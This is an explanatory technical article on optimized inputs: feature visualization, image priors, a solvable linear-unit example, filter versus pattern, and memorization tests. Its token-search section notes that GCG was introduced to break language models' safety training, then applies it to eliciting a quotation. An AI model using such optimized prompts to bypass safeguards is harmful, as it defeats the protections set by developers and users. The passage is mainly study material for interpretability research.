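# What optimized inputs reveal: training data, imposed priors and model mechanisms

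## What an optimized input is and what can shape it

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. Training uses examples to adjust the weights until the network's outputs come close to the answers its builders want. Input optimization keeps a trained network's weights fixed and changes the input instead, searching for an image or text that makes a chosen quantity, inside the network or at its output, as large as possible. The result of this search is called an optimized input.

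Physiologists had long done something similar by hand. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found a neuron in a cat's visual cortex that fired strongly for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues proposed a version for artificial neural networks in 2009 and called it activation maximization. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, trace the method to Hubel and Wiesel's experiment. When applied to images, activation maximization is now usually called feature visualization. The search normally targets a unit, meaning one neuron or one channel (a set of neurons that apply the same weights at different places in the image). A unit's activation is its numerical output for a given input.

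One could also look for the real images that activate the unit most. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) gives the standard reason for optimizing an image instead. Real images contain features that occur together, and a unit may respond to only one of them, whereas an optimized image should contain only the features that cause the response. Whether it does depends on the many other things that go into the optimization.

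### The objective

Most searches of this kind fit one formula:

maximize f(x) + λ log p(x) over all inputs x.

Here x is the input, either the pixel values of an image or a sequence of tokens (the words, word fragments and symbols that a language model takes in and outputs). f(x) is the single number the researcher wants to increase. It may be the activation of one neuron, the activation of a whole channel, or the score of an output class such as "ladybug".

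The choice of f matters. An image classifier computes a raw score z for every class and converts the scores into probabilities, so that class i receives e^(zᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(zⱼ) over all classes j. A search can therefore raise the probability of "ladybug" by lowering the scores of the other classes, without adding anything ladybug-like to the image. Both Zhu and Cangelosi and Olah and colleagues maximize the raw score for this reason, although Olah and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities may just be harder to optimize.

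The researcher chooses p(x), a probability density over inputs whose logarithm is high for inputs that look plausible and low for the rest. The weight λ ≥ 0 determines how much activation the search gives up for a more plausible input, and at λ = 0 the objective is f alone.

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) shows that if f(x) is the log of the probability the classifier gives to a class, and λ = 1, then by Bayes' rule the sum equals log p(x | class) up to a constant, so the optimum is the most probable input of that class. This holds only to the extent that the classifier and the density are both accurate. A cruder and very common choice is to subtract λ‖x‖², which is λ times the squared length of the input. This amounts to assuming a bell-shaped density centred on zero, and on images it produces mostly gray pictures with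 a few edges and patches of colour.

At the other extreme, the density follows some data set so tightly that the search in effect maximizes p(x) and hardly depends on f. Montavon and colleagues warn that such a prior can hide a model's failures. If the density is too loose, the optimum lies far from any real data. They advise erring on the loose side when checking a model, but worrying more about looseness when looking for a typical example of a concept that the model gets right.

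In a small comparison on handwritten digits, they kept the network the same and changed only the prior, using a squared-length penalty, a learned density, or a learned generator of images. The network classified every resulting digit with full certainty, but only the two learned priors produced sharp, realistic digits. The sharpness therefore came from the prior and was not reflected in the network's certainty.

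### Gradient ascent on pixels

Pixel values can change by arbitrarily small amounts, so ordinary calculus applies. The researcher starts from an image of random noise and runs the network forward to obtain f(x). A backward pass, the same calculation that training relies on, then gives the derivative of f with respect to every pixel value, in other words how much f would rise if that value went up slightly. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such derivatives. All the values then move a little in the direction that raises f,

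x ← x + η ∂f(x)/∂x,

where η is the step size, and the cycle starts again. If the objective includes a prior, its gradient joins the sum. Training uses the same machinery to change the weights while the inputs stay put.

The search may not end at the best image, because the function f has many separate peaks and the ascent climbs one near its starting point. Zhu and Cangelosi list the step size and the stopping rule as choices left to the researcher. They used 1,000 steps in all their experiments, which covered three convolutional networks and a vision transformer (a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches). Olah and colleagues used 2,560 steps. Without any prior, the search tends to produce an image full of fine-grained noise that still activates the unit strongly, so researchers add image regularizers that discourage such noise.

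### Searching over tokens

Text does not allow small steps. A language model has a fixed vocabulary, and no token lies a hundredth of the way from "dog" to "cat". Inside the model, however, each token becomes an embedding, a list of numbers, and the derivative with respect to those numbers does exist. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used it to estimate the effect of a swap without running the model on it, building on an earlier method, HotFlip. Let L be a loss, a number that the search tries to lower, let eᵢ be the embedding of the token now at position i, and let e′ be the embedding of a possible replacement. The estimated change in L is then

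(e′ − eᵢ)ᵀ ∂L/∂eᵢ.

One backward pass supplies the derivative for every position at once, and each estimate then takes a single multiplication of two lists of numbers. With the 32,000-token vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2 models, a 14-token prompt has 448,000 possible single swaps, and the search can estimate the effect of all of them with little computation. The estimates are rough because the formula treats L as a straight line, and the embeddings of two words are much too far apart for that to be reliable. So the search uses the estimates only to draw up a shortlist, runs the model on candidates from that list, and compares their actual losses. Wallace and colleagues started from the word "the", repeated, and kept several partial solutions as they worked through the positions from left to right.

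Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, follows the same plan with more chance in it. Andy Zou and colleagues introduced it in 2023 to break the safety training of language models, but the loop has no special connection to harmful text. Take as the target a line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." In the version that Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, spell out, the search goes as follows:

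1. Fix the length of the prompt, say 14 tokens, and fill it with random tokens from the vocabulary.
2. Run the model on the prompt followed by the target. The loss is the average, over the target's tokens, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token after everything before it.
3. Compute the gradient and list, for every position in the prompt, the k replacements with the largest estimated drop in loss.
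4. Make a batch of copies of the prompt. In each copy, pick one position at random and put in a random token from that position's list.
5. Run the model on all the copies and keep the one with the lowest loss.
6. Return to step 2, until the steps run out or the target has become the model's most probable continuation.

In this pseudocode the best copy replaces the old prompt even if the old prompt had a lower loss, so the loss can go up between rounds. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) describes the same loop and stresses that the start is arbitrary and the number of tokens is constant. For this loop, f in the general objective is minus the loss and λ is zero. *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) explicitly describes GCG as the special case of its search with a single prompt and no fluency penalty. That penalty is the text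 counterpart of log p(x).

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, used GCG to search for a prompt that would make Llama 2 13B produce the Gretzky line. The search returned 14 tokens, including "returned Zach Evangel Hi ejemplo", a Chinese character, a Korean character and the name Carol Brown. This prompt contains none of the quotation's words, but the model assigns a high probability to the quotation's 17 tokens when they follow it.

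### Four sources of what comes out

What can anyone learn about Llama 2 from such a string? That depends on where its properties come from, and there are four candidates.

The mechanism is the computation by which the network turns an input into an activation or an output. Researchers test claims about it by changing part of the input or the network and measuring the effect. Learned data statistics are regularities in the training data that the network has absorbed and may use. The imposed prior is any preference for natural-looking inputs that the researcher adds. It can be a penalty (a regularizer), a restriction on how the search may build the input, or a generative model, which is a second network that produces realistic images or text. An optimizer artifact is a property of the result that the search itself causes, through its starting point, random seed, fixed prompt length or stopping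 rule.

The Gretzky case has no imposed prior. A learned data statistic seems the natural explanation for the success, since the line circulates widely and a model that has seen it often should need little prompting to produce it. Schwarzschild and colleagues based a test on this idea, counting a text as memorized if the search finds a prompt for it with fewer tokens than the text. On Pythia-1.4B, a small model with public training data, 47 percent of 100 famous quotations passed, but only 11 percent did after ChatGPT had paraphrased them. As sanity checks, they tried 100 strings of random tokens and a set of news sentences from after the model's training, and never found a shorter prompt for any of them. They also replaced GCG with a random search that uses no gradients. It optimized slightly worse but showed the same differences between the kinds of text, which is evidence that a peculiarity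 of GCG doesn't cause them.

Cooper and colleagues then found an exception. They took a 23-token sentence that the basketball player Jalen Brunson spoke during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after Llama 2 was trained, and the search found a 22-token prompt for it. Because the prompt is shorter than the sentence, the test counts the sentence as memorized, even though it did not exist when the model was trained. The prompt contains several of the sentence's words, including "allowed", "worst" and "possible scenario", so the model may well be partly copying from the prompt. One sentence does not erase the gap between quotations and fresh news that Schwarzschild and colleagues measured over whole sets, but it shows that a short prompt for a text does not by itself prove that the text was in the training data.

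The same replication also found an optimizer artifact. The released code stops as soon as every target token is the most probable one at its position, which it checks by scoring the whole text in a single pass. When the code stops, the prompt often meets this condition by only a small margin. Tiny numerical differences can then change one token when the model generates text token by token, and everything after it can diverge from the target. In 11 of 16 runs, the code reported success but the model did not generate the target. Cooper and colleagues therefore required an average probability (a geometric mean) of at least 0.9 per target token. This criterion is more robust, but it still guarantees a complete 23-token sentence a probability of only about 0.09.

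The starting point of a search can matter as much as the stopping rule. Thompson and colleagues searched 60 times for text that activates one neuron of Pythia-12B, changing only the random starting point. The highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Someone who ran the search only once, from a bad starting point, would have described the neuron using prompts that activate it only weakly.

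The four sources are not always easy to tell apart. For example, many image searches take their steps in rescaled coordinates, which slows the buildup of fine-grained noise. Strictly speaking, this changes the search's path and not the location of the peaks, so its effects should count as optimizer artifacts. But it can also change which peak the search ends on, and Olah and colleagues say they cannot tell whether it only speeds up the search or acts as an additional regularizer.

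The phrase "training distribution prior" is more troublesome because it has two meanings. It can refer to regularities in the training images that the network learned and that therefore appear in the optimized image, or to something the researcher added, such as a density p(x) fitted to those same training images. An optimized image can look like the training data for either reason, but the resemblance is a finding about the network only in the first case. In the second, it would have appeared even if the network had learned no such regularities. Since p(x) often comes from the network's own training data, the look of the image alone doesn't show which explanation is correct. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, shows side by side the results of seven methods on the same image classifier, each with a different image prior.

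An optimized input can reflect statistics learned from the training data and still reveal the model's mechanism. Wallace and colleagues found that putting the word "nobody" in front of a sentence made models judge that it contradicted another sentence, almost regardless of what the two said. They traced such words to biases in the models' training set. The effect of adding the word shows that the models use this learned statistic to compute their answer.

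### A unit simple enough to solve by hand

A unit with two inputs is enough to watch a prior at work. Let the activation be a weighted sum, f(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The whole mechanism is then the pair of weights w. As the prior, take a Gaussian density with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, a table that holds the variance of each input and the covariance between them. Its logarithm is −½xᵀΣ⁻¹x plus a constant, so the objective becomes

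w·x − (λ/2) xᵀΣ⁻¹x.

The derivative is w − λΣ⁻¹x. Setting it to zero gives the optimum

x* = Σw/λ.

This is the only peak, so every search that takes small enough steps and runs long enough reaches it. Now let both inputs have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, with λ = 1.

Suppose first that w = (1, 0), so that the second input has no effect on the unit. The optimum is (1, 0.9), where the second input is nearly as large as the first because of the prior. Both (1, 0) and (1, 0.9) give an activation of 1, but a large first input with a second input of zero is improbable under this prior, so the penalty is 2.63 at (1, 0) and only 0.5 at (1, 0.9).

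With w = (1, −0.9) the opposite happens. The unit depends heavily on the second input, yet that input is zero at the optimum, (0.19, 0). A high first input with a low second one activates this unit best, but that combination is rare because the two inputs nearly always rise and fall together. The point (1, −0.9) would give an activation of 1.81 at a penalty of about 9.

If Σ is the identity matrix, which amounts to a prior that treats the inputs as unrelated, the optimum is w in both cases.

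| Weights w | Inputs that affect the unit | Optimum, Σ the identity | Optimum, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | the first | (1, 0) | (1, 0.9) |
| (1, −0.9) | both | (1, −0.9) | (0.19, 0) |

Intervening on the second input exposes both errors. With weights (1, 0) and input (1, 0.9), setting the second input to zero leaves the activation at 1. With weights (1, −0.9) and input (0.19, 0), raising the second input by 1 lowers the activation by 0.9.

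Weakening the penalty does not help here, because a smaller λ makes x* longer but leaves its direction the same. At λ = 0 there is no optimum, since w·x grows without limit, and the result depends on where the search starts and when it stops. The stopping rule also matters with the penalty in place. For w = (1, 0), a search that starts at (0, 0) with step size 0.1 reaches (0.1, 0) after one step and about (0.45, 0.35) after ten, then gradually approaches (1, 0.9), so stopping early happens to give a more faithful picture of this unit.

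The prior can affect the result even when the objective has no penalty term containing p(x). Olah and colleagues recommend running the search in coordinates in which natural images have no correlations and equal variance in every direction. For the linear unit, one step of gradient ascent in these coordinates moves the input in the direction Σw in the original coordinates, which again gives the second input.

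If the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ, the average of all inputs that produce a given activation is proportional to Σw, just like the input optimized under the Gaussian prior. In this example, an optimized input with a perfectly matched prior therefore shows only what a collection of dataset examples would have shown. It loses the advantage that led researchers to use optimization, which was separating causes from things that occur alongside them.

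### Filters and patterns

So far the weights have been arbitrary. Suppose now that the unit learned them, by a least-squares fit of w·x to some label y, and that Σ is the covariance matrix of the training data, with all variables measured from their means. The fit gives w = Σ⁻¹Cov(x, y), where Cov(x, y) lists the covariance of each input with the label. The optimum under the data-matched prior is therefore

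x* = Σw/λ = ΣΣ⁻¹Cov(x, y)/λ = Cov(x, y)/λ.

The weights no longer appear in the expression, so one could draw this "visualization of the unit" from the data set and its labels alone, before training anything. Both rows of the table are examples. A label equal to x₁ has covariances (1, 0.9) with the two inputs, and the fit returns the weights (1, 0). A label equal to x₁ − 0.9x₂ has covariances (0.19, 0), and the fit returns (1, −0.9).

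The same problem arises in neuroimaging when researchers train a classifier on brain recordings and take large weights as a sign that the brain process of interest is active at those sensors. The simplest counterexample in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) has two channels. The first records the signal of interest plus a strong disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and the second records only the disturbance. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, with weights (1, −1), so the second gets as much weight as the first even though it contains none of the signal. The unit with weights (1, −0.9) above is the same case with slightly different numbers.

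Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter, which specifies how to combine the channels in order to extract a signal. A pattern specifies how strongly the signal appears in each channel. For a single linear output the two are related by

pattern ∝ Σw = Cov(x, w·x),

the covariance of each channel with the model's output. This is the optimized input from the linear example, up to scale. In another of their examples the best filter is proportional to (1, 2), with twice the weight on a channel in which the two conditions do not differ, and the formula turns it into a pattern proportional to (1, 0). Filter and pattern coincide in general only if the channels are uncorrelated, which recordings from neighbouring places in a brain are not. Neither are neighbouring pixels.

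Patterns and filters can differ greatly. In a simulation with 64 channels and 100 generated data sets, the patterns had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true distribution of the signal. The filters had a correlation of 0.44 without regularization and 0.65 or 0.76 with the two common kinds. Although regularization helped in this simulation, Haufe and colleagues deny that it makes weights interpretable in general, because a simple filter can correspond to a complicated pattern and vice versa. The conversion is still used. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applies it to models that predict behaviour from brain connections.

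The pattern is the right thing for a neuroscientist to look at, because they are studying the brain and the classifier is only an instrument. Someone who studies a neural network is studying the instrument itself, so they need the filter, but a prior that matches the data replaces the filter with the pattern. The pattern still shows how the inputs vary together with the unit's output, and anyone who knows Σ can undo the multiplication to recover w, but a person can't do this just by looking at a picture.

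The exact cancellation needs a linear model and an ordinary least-squares fit. Haufe and colleagues extend it to linear discriminant analysis, a standard classifier, but note that it is no longer exact when the fit uses regularization or another loss. For nonlinear models, they expect a formula only in very special cases. A deep network has no single w, because the gradient of a unit changes from one input to the next, so simply multiplying by Σ⁻¹ can't remove what the prior contributed. The intervention does carry over to deep networks. One can change only the suspicious part of the optimized input and measure whether the activation changes.

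## Feature visualization of an image classifier and its dependence on the regularizer

We can check the picture for a unit with two inputs against its weights, but we can't do this for a unit deep inside GoogLeNet, a 22-layer classifier trained on about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. *Feature Visualization* shows images optimized for GoogLeNet, most of which maximize a whole channel. They contain recognizable fur, balls and animal faces, but plain gradient ascent does not produce such pictures.

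### Noise without a prior

Plain ascent produces noise made up of high-frequency patterns, which change from one pixel to the next and look like nothing in photographs. A long search also brings out some of what the unit detects in ordinary images, but the noise still dominates, and a carefully chosen step size does not remove it. Olah and colleagues link the patterns to adversarial examples, inputs that fool a network through changes a person would hardly notice, but say they do not fully understand why the patterns form.

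The gradient is part of the explanation. A convolution applies a small filter at many places in the image, and a strided convolution skips some places to make the result smaller. Take a row of pixels and a filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time. Its windows cover pixels 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 7, so pixels 3 and 5 lie in two windows but pixel 4 lies in only one. The backward pass computes each pixel's gradient by adding the contributions of all the windows that contain it. Even if every window contributes equally, pixel 3 gets twice the gradient of pixel 4, and in two dimensions the ratio can reach four to one. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each window, sends the whole gradient to one place and none to its neighbours. The gradient comes out as a checkerboard of large and small values, which gradient ascent adds to the image at every step. *Deconvolution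 and Checkerboard Artifacts* traces the checkerboards in the output of image-generating networks to the same kind of uneven overlap.

Later work only partly fits this account. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) got clear images from early layers of an image generator with hardly any regularization, which is expected if each convolutional block on the gradient's path adds noise. But in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found far too much high-frequency energy in images optimized for a vision transformer. Vision transformers normally cut the image into patches that do not overlap, so uneven overlap cannot be the only cause.

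### What each remedy suppresses and adds

The most direct way to reduce the noise is to penalize high frequencies. A common penalty is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect, because it amounts to a squared penalty on each frequency that is larger for higher frequencies. Edges are also high-frequency features, so these methods weaken them along with the noise and favour smooth images. A bilateral filter, which blurs the image but preserves edges, works slightly better.

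Another remedy is to transform the image at random before each step. Olah and colleagues shift it by up to 16 pixels, rescale it by up to 5 percent, rotate it by up to 5 degrees and shift it again by up to 8 pixels. The search then in effect maximizes the average of f over these versions. A one-pixel shift misaligns a checkerboard that lined up with the network's strides but leaves a dog's ear recognizable. The method assumes that the unit tolerates such changes. If a unit depends on exact position or angle, the search will favour a blunter pattern that scores well on average.

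The third remedy is to run the search in coordinates in which natural images have no correlations. A Fourier transform rewrites the image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, which removes the correlations between positions. The method then scales the waves so that all frequencies have equal energy in natural images, and removes the correlations between colours, which it measures on the training set. The image is x = Az, where A is a fixed invertible matrix, and the search changes z. The gradient with respect to z is Aᵀ∇f(x), which is zero exactly where ∇f(x) is zero, so the peaks stay in the same places. But a gradient step in z with step size η moves the image by ηAAᵀ∇f(x) instead of η∇f(x), so the search can follow a different path and end on a different peak.

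A function with two peaks shows how. Let a be the strength of a coarse pattern and b the strength of a fine one, both at least zero, and let

f(a, b) = a² + 2b² − a⁴ − b⁴ − 6a²b².

f has two peaks, one of height 0.25 at (0.71, 0) and one of height 1 at (0, 1). From (0.01, 0.01), ordinary ascent raises b about twice as fast as a and ends at (0, 1), on the fine pattern. If we instead write a = 2a′ and take the steps in a′ and b, each step moves a four times as far as before. a then grows faster than b, and the search ends at (0.71, 0), on the coarse pattern, although that peak is lower.

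It is unclear whether the same thing happens in GoogLeNet, and Olah and colleagues report evidence for both answers. Images from ordinary gradient ascent keep improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, which suggests that it is merely slow. But with all other regularizers off, the new coordinates seem to reduce the high-frequency patterns.

### From no regularization to dataset examples

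Olah and colleagues order all these methods by how strongly they regularize the search. Without any regularizer, the search finds adversarial examples. Frequency penalties, random transformations and learned priors are progressively stronger, and the strongest constraint is to use dataset examples, which limits the search to real images. Strong regularization makes the results more realistic but increases the risk of misleading correlations, while weak regularization avoids these correlations but shows less about how the network behaves in ordinary use.

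This ordering limits their main argument for optimization, which is that it separates causes from mere correlates. The argument holds for weak regularizers but becomes less convincing as they get stronger. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a unit that responds to a photograph of a lawn mower on grass. The photograph alone cannot show whether the grass matters to the response. The paper argues that we can be more confident it does if an image synthesized for the unit also contains grass. But the search used a generator trained on ImageNet photographs, and such a prior can add grass even if the grass doesn't affect the unit, just as the correlated prior supplied the second input of the linear unit with weights (1, 0). Painting over the grass and measuring the activation again would show whether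 it matters.

Olah and colleagues acknowledge that learned priors give the most photorealistic images but may make it unclear which parts of an image came from the classifier and which from the prior.

### One unit, several pictures

A single optimized image can mislead even with a suitable prior. For unit 143 in GoogLeNet's layer mixed4a, optimization produced an image with eyes and only downward-curving edges, and anyone who saw it alone might conclude that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues then optimized several images together and rewarded them for being different. They measured each image's texture by how strongly each pair of channels was active in the same places, and subtracted the similarity between these measurements from the objective. Some of the new images had no eyes and one had upward-curving edges, but they shared the texture of fur. Dataset examples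 were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur closely enough to activate the unit.

The added diversity term can also introduce unrelated details, such as eyes, which is the example Olah and colleagues give. A missing feature is therefore better evidence than a present one. If an image without eyes strongly activates the unit, the unit does not need eyes, but an image with eyes proves little. In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) turned this into a method for finding which changes to an image leave a unit's response the same.

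Some units respond to more than one kind of object. Unit 55 in layer mixed4e responds to cats, foxes and car bodies, so a picture of only a cat would be accurate but incomplete.

### A generator as the prior

The generator of Nguyen and colleagues is a network G that turns a code y, a list of numbers, into an image. It had learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations they cause in a late layer of CaffeNet, an eight-layer classifier, while a further network tried to tell its images from real ones. The search holds both G and the classifier fixed and changes only the code, to maximize

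f(G(y)) − λ‖y‖, with λ = 0.005.

The method also keeps each number in the code within a range that real images produce. The gradient runs from the unit back through the classifier to the image, and from there through the generator to the code, so the search can only return images that the generator can produce. The results looked almost real and were the best of their time, but Nguyen and colleagues had also chosen the search settings for image quality. They found no correlation between how strongly an image activated its unit and how recognizable the image was.

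To test whether the features in the images came from the units or from the prior, the researchers trained three new classifiers on 2,000 classes each, 1,000 with ordinary ImageNet images and 1,000 with altered copies. They cut the altered images into quarters and reassembled them in random order for the first classifier, swapped the colour channels for the second, and blurred the images for the third. They then used the same generator on all the output units. Units for ordinary classes mostly gave coherent, naturally coloured, sharp images, while units for altered classes gave cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail, depending on the classifier.

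So the generator can produce unnatural images when those images strongly activate a unit. A prior that imposed natural structure on everything would have failed this test. However, the test covers only large, visible properties, and Nguyen and colleagues judged the results by eye. It does not show that a particular detail in a realistic image, such as the grass, came from the unit.

Other results in the same paper show a larger role for the prior. With the same classifier throughout, the images typically consisted of repeated fragments when the generator worked from codes of CaffeNet's convolutional layers, and coherent objects appeared only with codes from later layers. Image quality also fell when the classifier was GoogLeNet, and fell further with the deeper ResNet, perhaps because the generator had learned from CaffeNet's activations or because gradients propagate poorly through deep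 networks. In either case, a poor image from ResNet is weak evidence that the unit is poorly defined.

The paper's best use of the generator is to suggest hypotheses that can then be tested. Nguyen and colleagues synthesized videos for a network that classifies human activities, and the frames did not follow one another smoothly, which suggested that the network ignores their order. To test this, they shuffled the frames of a real video, and the network's decision hardly changed.

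The argument for strong priors is that weak ones produce noise-like images, while a network in use receives photographs, and its behaviour on noise may have little to do with its behaviour on photographs. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, cite findings that synthetic images explain little more to people than natural ones, and that networks process the two differently. Both findings favour staying near real images. The objection is that a learned prior adds knowledge of the world that the unit may lack. Fel and colleagues go further than *Feature Visualization* and call it impossible to separate what the prior contributes from what the unit contributes.

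### Fixing the spectrum

Fel and colleagues therefore looked for the least prior that still works on large networks. The Fourier transform describes each wave in an image by a magnitude, meaning how strong the wave is, and a phase, meaning where its crests lie. People recognize objects mainly by phase. The method, MACO, sets all the magnitudes r to their average over ImageNet and searches only over the phases φ:

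maximize the average of f(τ(x)) over random transformations τ, where x = F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ)).

F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, and the transformations are random crops and added noise. Unlike the older searches in Fourier coordinates, this one cannot reach every image, because every picture, for every unit, has the same amounts of coarse and fine detail, taken from the photographs. Fel and colleagues rightly say that MACO needs no generative model, but its prior is a hard constraint. Even a unit that detects only a fine, regular mesh would get a picture with the coarse waves of an average photograph.

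On FlexiViT, a vision transformer, more natural images activated the class unit less. The average class score was 5.05 with crops and noise, 8.18 without the crops, and 11.7 without either. Removing both also raised the FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, from 208 to 325.

These figures concern the crops and the noise. The nearest comparison for the fixed magnitudes is between MACO and the 2017 method when both ran without transformations. Their results were nearly the same, with a class score of 11.7 and an FID of 325 for MACO, and 12.4 and 313 for the older method. The fixed magnitudes seem to have done little for realism on their own. MACO had an advantage only when combined with crops and noise, where its FID was 211 against 259 for the older method. Fel and colleagues also tested MACO with human participants, and they acknowledge that a realistic image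 need not be a good explanation. They add that an image may have to leave the natural spectrum to reveal a spurious feature that a network relies on.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) instead relies more on dataset examples. It changes an image until its activations in a few layers have the same distribution as those of a set of reference images, rather than maximizing the unit's activation. The reference images are photographs of the class or, for an inner unit, the image patches that activate it most. To keep out a background such as the grass behind a bird, the method can weight each activation by its estimated contribution to the unit.

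ResNet50 assigned 99.9 percent of the resulting images to the intended class, but only 29.4 percent of MACO's. CLIP, an independent model, recognized 66.6 percent of the resulting images, close to its 69.1 percent for real photographs. But the references were photographs of the class, so an image that reproduces their statistics ought to look like the class, largely regardless of what the class unit computes. MACO's low figure evidently depends on the networks and settings, since other classifiers recognized between 48 and 97 percent of its images in tests by Fel and colleagues.

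### Sampling under a diffusion prior

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask for a whole distribution of images instead of a single best one. Let p be the distribution of natural images and s(x) the activation of interest. Among all distributions q whose average activation is at least m, they choose the one closest to p, in the sense of the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p), which is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q. The solution is

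q(x) ∝ p(x)·e^(βs(x)),

where β ≥ 0 increases with the target m. The logarithm of q is βs(x) + log p(x) plus a constant. The most probable image under q is therefore the solution of the general objective f(x) + λ log p(x), with s for f and λ = 1/β. What is new is that Zhou and colleagues draw samples from q and do not climb to its peak. In high dimensions a peak can be very unlike a typical sample. The peak of a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions is the zero vector, for example, but nearly all samples have a length close to 32.

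However, sampling does not separate the unit's influence from the prior's. For the linear unit with a Gaussian prior, q is also Gaussian, with mean βΣw and covariance Σ. With weights (1, 0), correlation 0.9 and β = 1, the samples centre on (1, 0.9), so the second input is again high even though it has no effect on the unit.

In practice p is a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in many small steps. At every step the method predicts the finished image, computes the gradient of s there and nudges the process in that direction. Zhou and colleagues apply the method to DINOv3, a large vision model, and target features from a variant of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The hope is that each feature stands for one thing,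 whereas a single unit may respond to both cats and cars. *SALVE* (2025) still uses the 2017 recipe to visualize such features, with total variation, a squared-length penalty and random transformations.

Zhou and colleagues tested the influence of the prior by replacing the ImageNet diffusion model with one trained on only 70,000 pictures of faces. Across 100 features, one automatic score of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, while another hardly changed (6.78 to 6.74). They conclude that the explanations hold relative to the chosen prior. But both scores measure how good the images look. To judge the prior's influence, one would need to know how often faces appeared in the pictures of features unrelated to faces, which neither score measures.

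Zhou and colleagues also varied β for one feature. As the average activation rose from almost zero to 16, the samples moved steadily away from what the diffusion model generates without guidance, so the feature does affect the samples. For another feature, low-activation samples showed green, court-like surfaces with lines, and high-activation samples showed a tennis ball. They interpret the court as part of what the feature represents, but it could equally appear because the diffusion model associates courts with tennis balls. Covering the ball and the court in turn would show which of them drives the activation.

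A prior can also be so strong that the search finds no image that activates its target strongly. *DEXTER* (2025) optimizes a text prompt for Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, so that the generated image activates a chosen unit of a classifier. When Zhou and colleagues tried it on a DINOv3 feature, the best image reached an activation of 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. They attribute this to the prompt, since many features are hard to describe in words. This result is for a single feature. The low activation makes the failure easy to detect, but when the prior adds a plausible detail to a strongly activating image, the activation does not reveal it.

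Zhou and colleagues argue that natural images are a suitable reference because people can inspect them directly and DINOv3 is a model of natural images. They concede that such a prior may favour natural-looking evidence and miss unnatural patterns that influence the model.

### Features inside an image generator

Szokalski and Modrzejewski applied the method to a diffusion model, searching for inputs that activate sparse-autoencoder features in one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Much of the prior here comes from the image where the ascent starts, which they generate while artificially amplifying the feature, a technique called steering. Without steering, the ascent ended in noise for every channel and feature in their comparison.

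The starting image can contain things unrelated to the target. When Szokalski and Modrzejewski compared steering strengths, before any ascent, one raw channel seemed to produce a house at a low strength. The same house appeared for unrelated channels with the same random seed, so it came from the seed. Running the same seed on other units takes little compute and catches errors that examining one image would not reveal.

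The effect of each regularizer also depended on the kind of target. Total variation and gradient smoothing helped with raw channels but not with sparse-autoencoder features, which did better with a penalty that keeps the input's mean and variance near their normal values. For feature 14, weak regularization produced a muddy, crowd-like texture, while stronger random transformations produced a cable, which also appears in the dataset examples. Szokalski and Modrzejewski suggest that the regularizer helped the search escape a poor local maximum. But they chose their settings by looking at the results, and if agreement with dataset examples guided that choice, it is not independent confirmation.

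The most convincing case is feature 9984, whose optimized images consistently show strokes running from top left to bottom right. The dataset examples share no object or texture, only a composition along that diagonal, which is hard to notice without the optimized images. The optimized images activate the feature at 7 or more, compared with 3 to 4 in normal operation. The steered images show no consistent diagonal, so it is unlikely to come from the starting point. All evaluation was by eye, but this claim would be easy to test by mirroring the dataset examples, which reverses the diagonal but keeps the same objects, and measuring whether the activation drops.

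## Whether optimized images help people predict what a unit does

Most researchers who made optimized images judged them by eye. A stricter test is to have people use the images to predict how strongly a unit will respond to new images. If an optimized image shows what makes the unit respond, people who have studied it should be able to do this. If it also separates causes from things that merely occur alongside them, as Olah and colleagues argued, they should do better than people who have seen only dataset examples.

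### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran this test on channels inside GoogLeNet, using optimized images made by the 2017 method, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants in each trial of the main comparison saw nine reference images that activate a channel strongly and nine that activate it as little as possible. They had to pick which of two new photographs activates the channel strongly. The two photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's range of activations on ImageNet. The reference images were either all optimized or all photographs, and a control condition had none.

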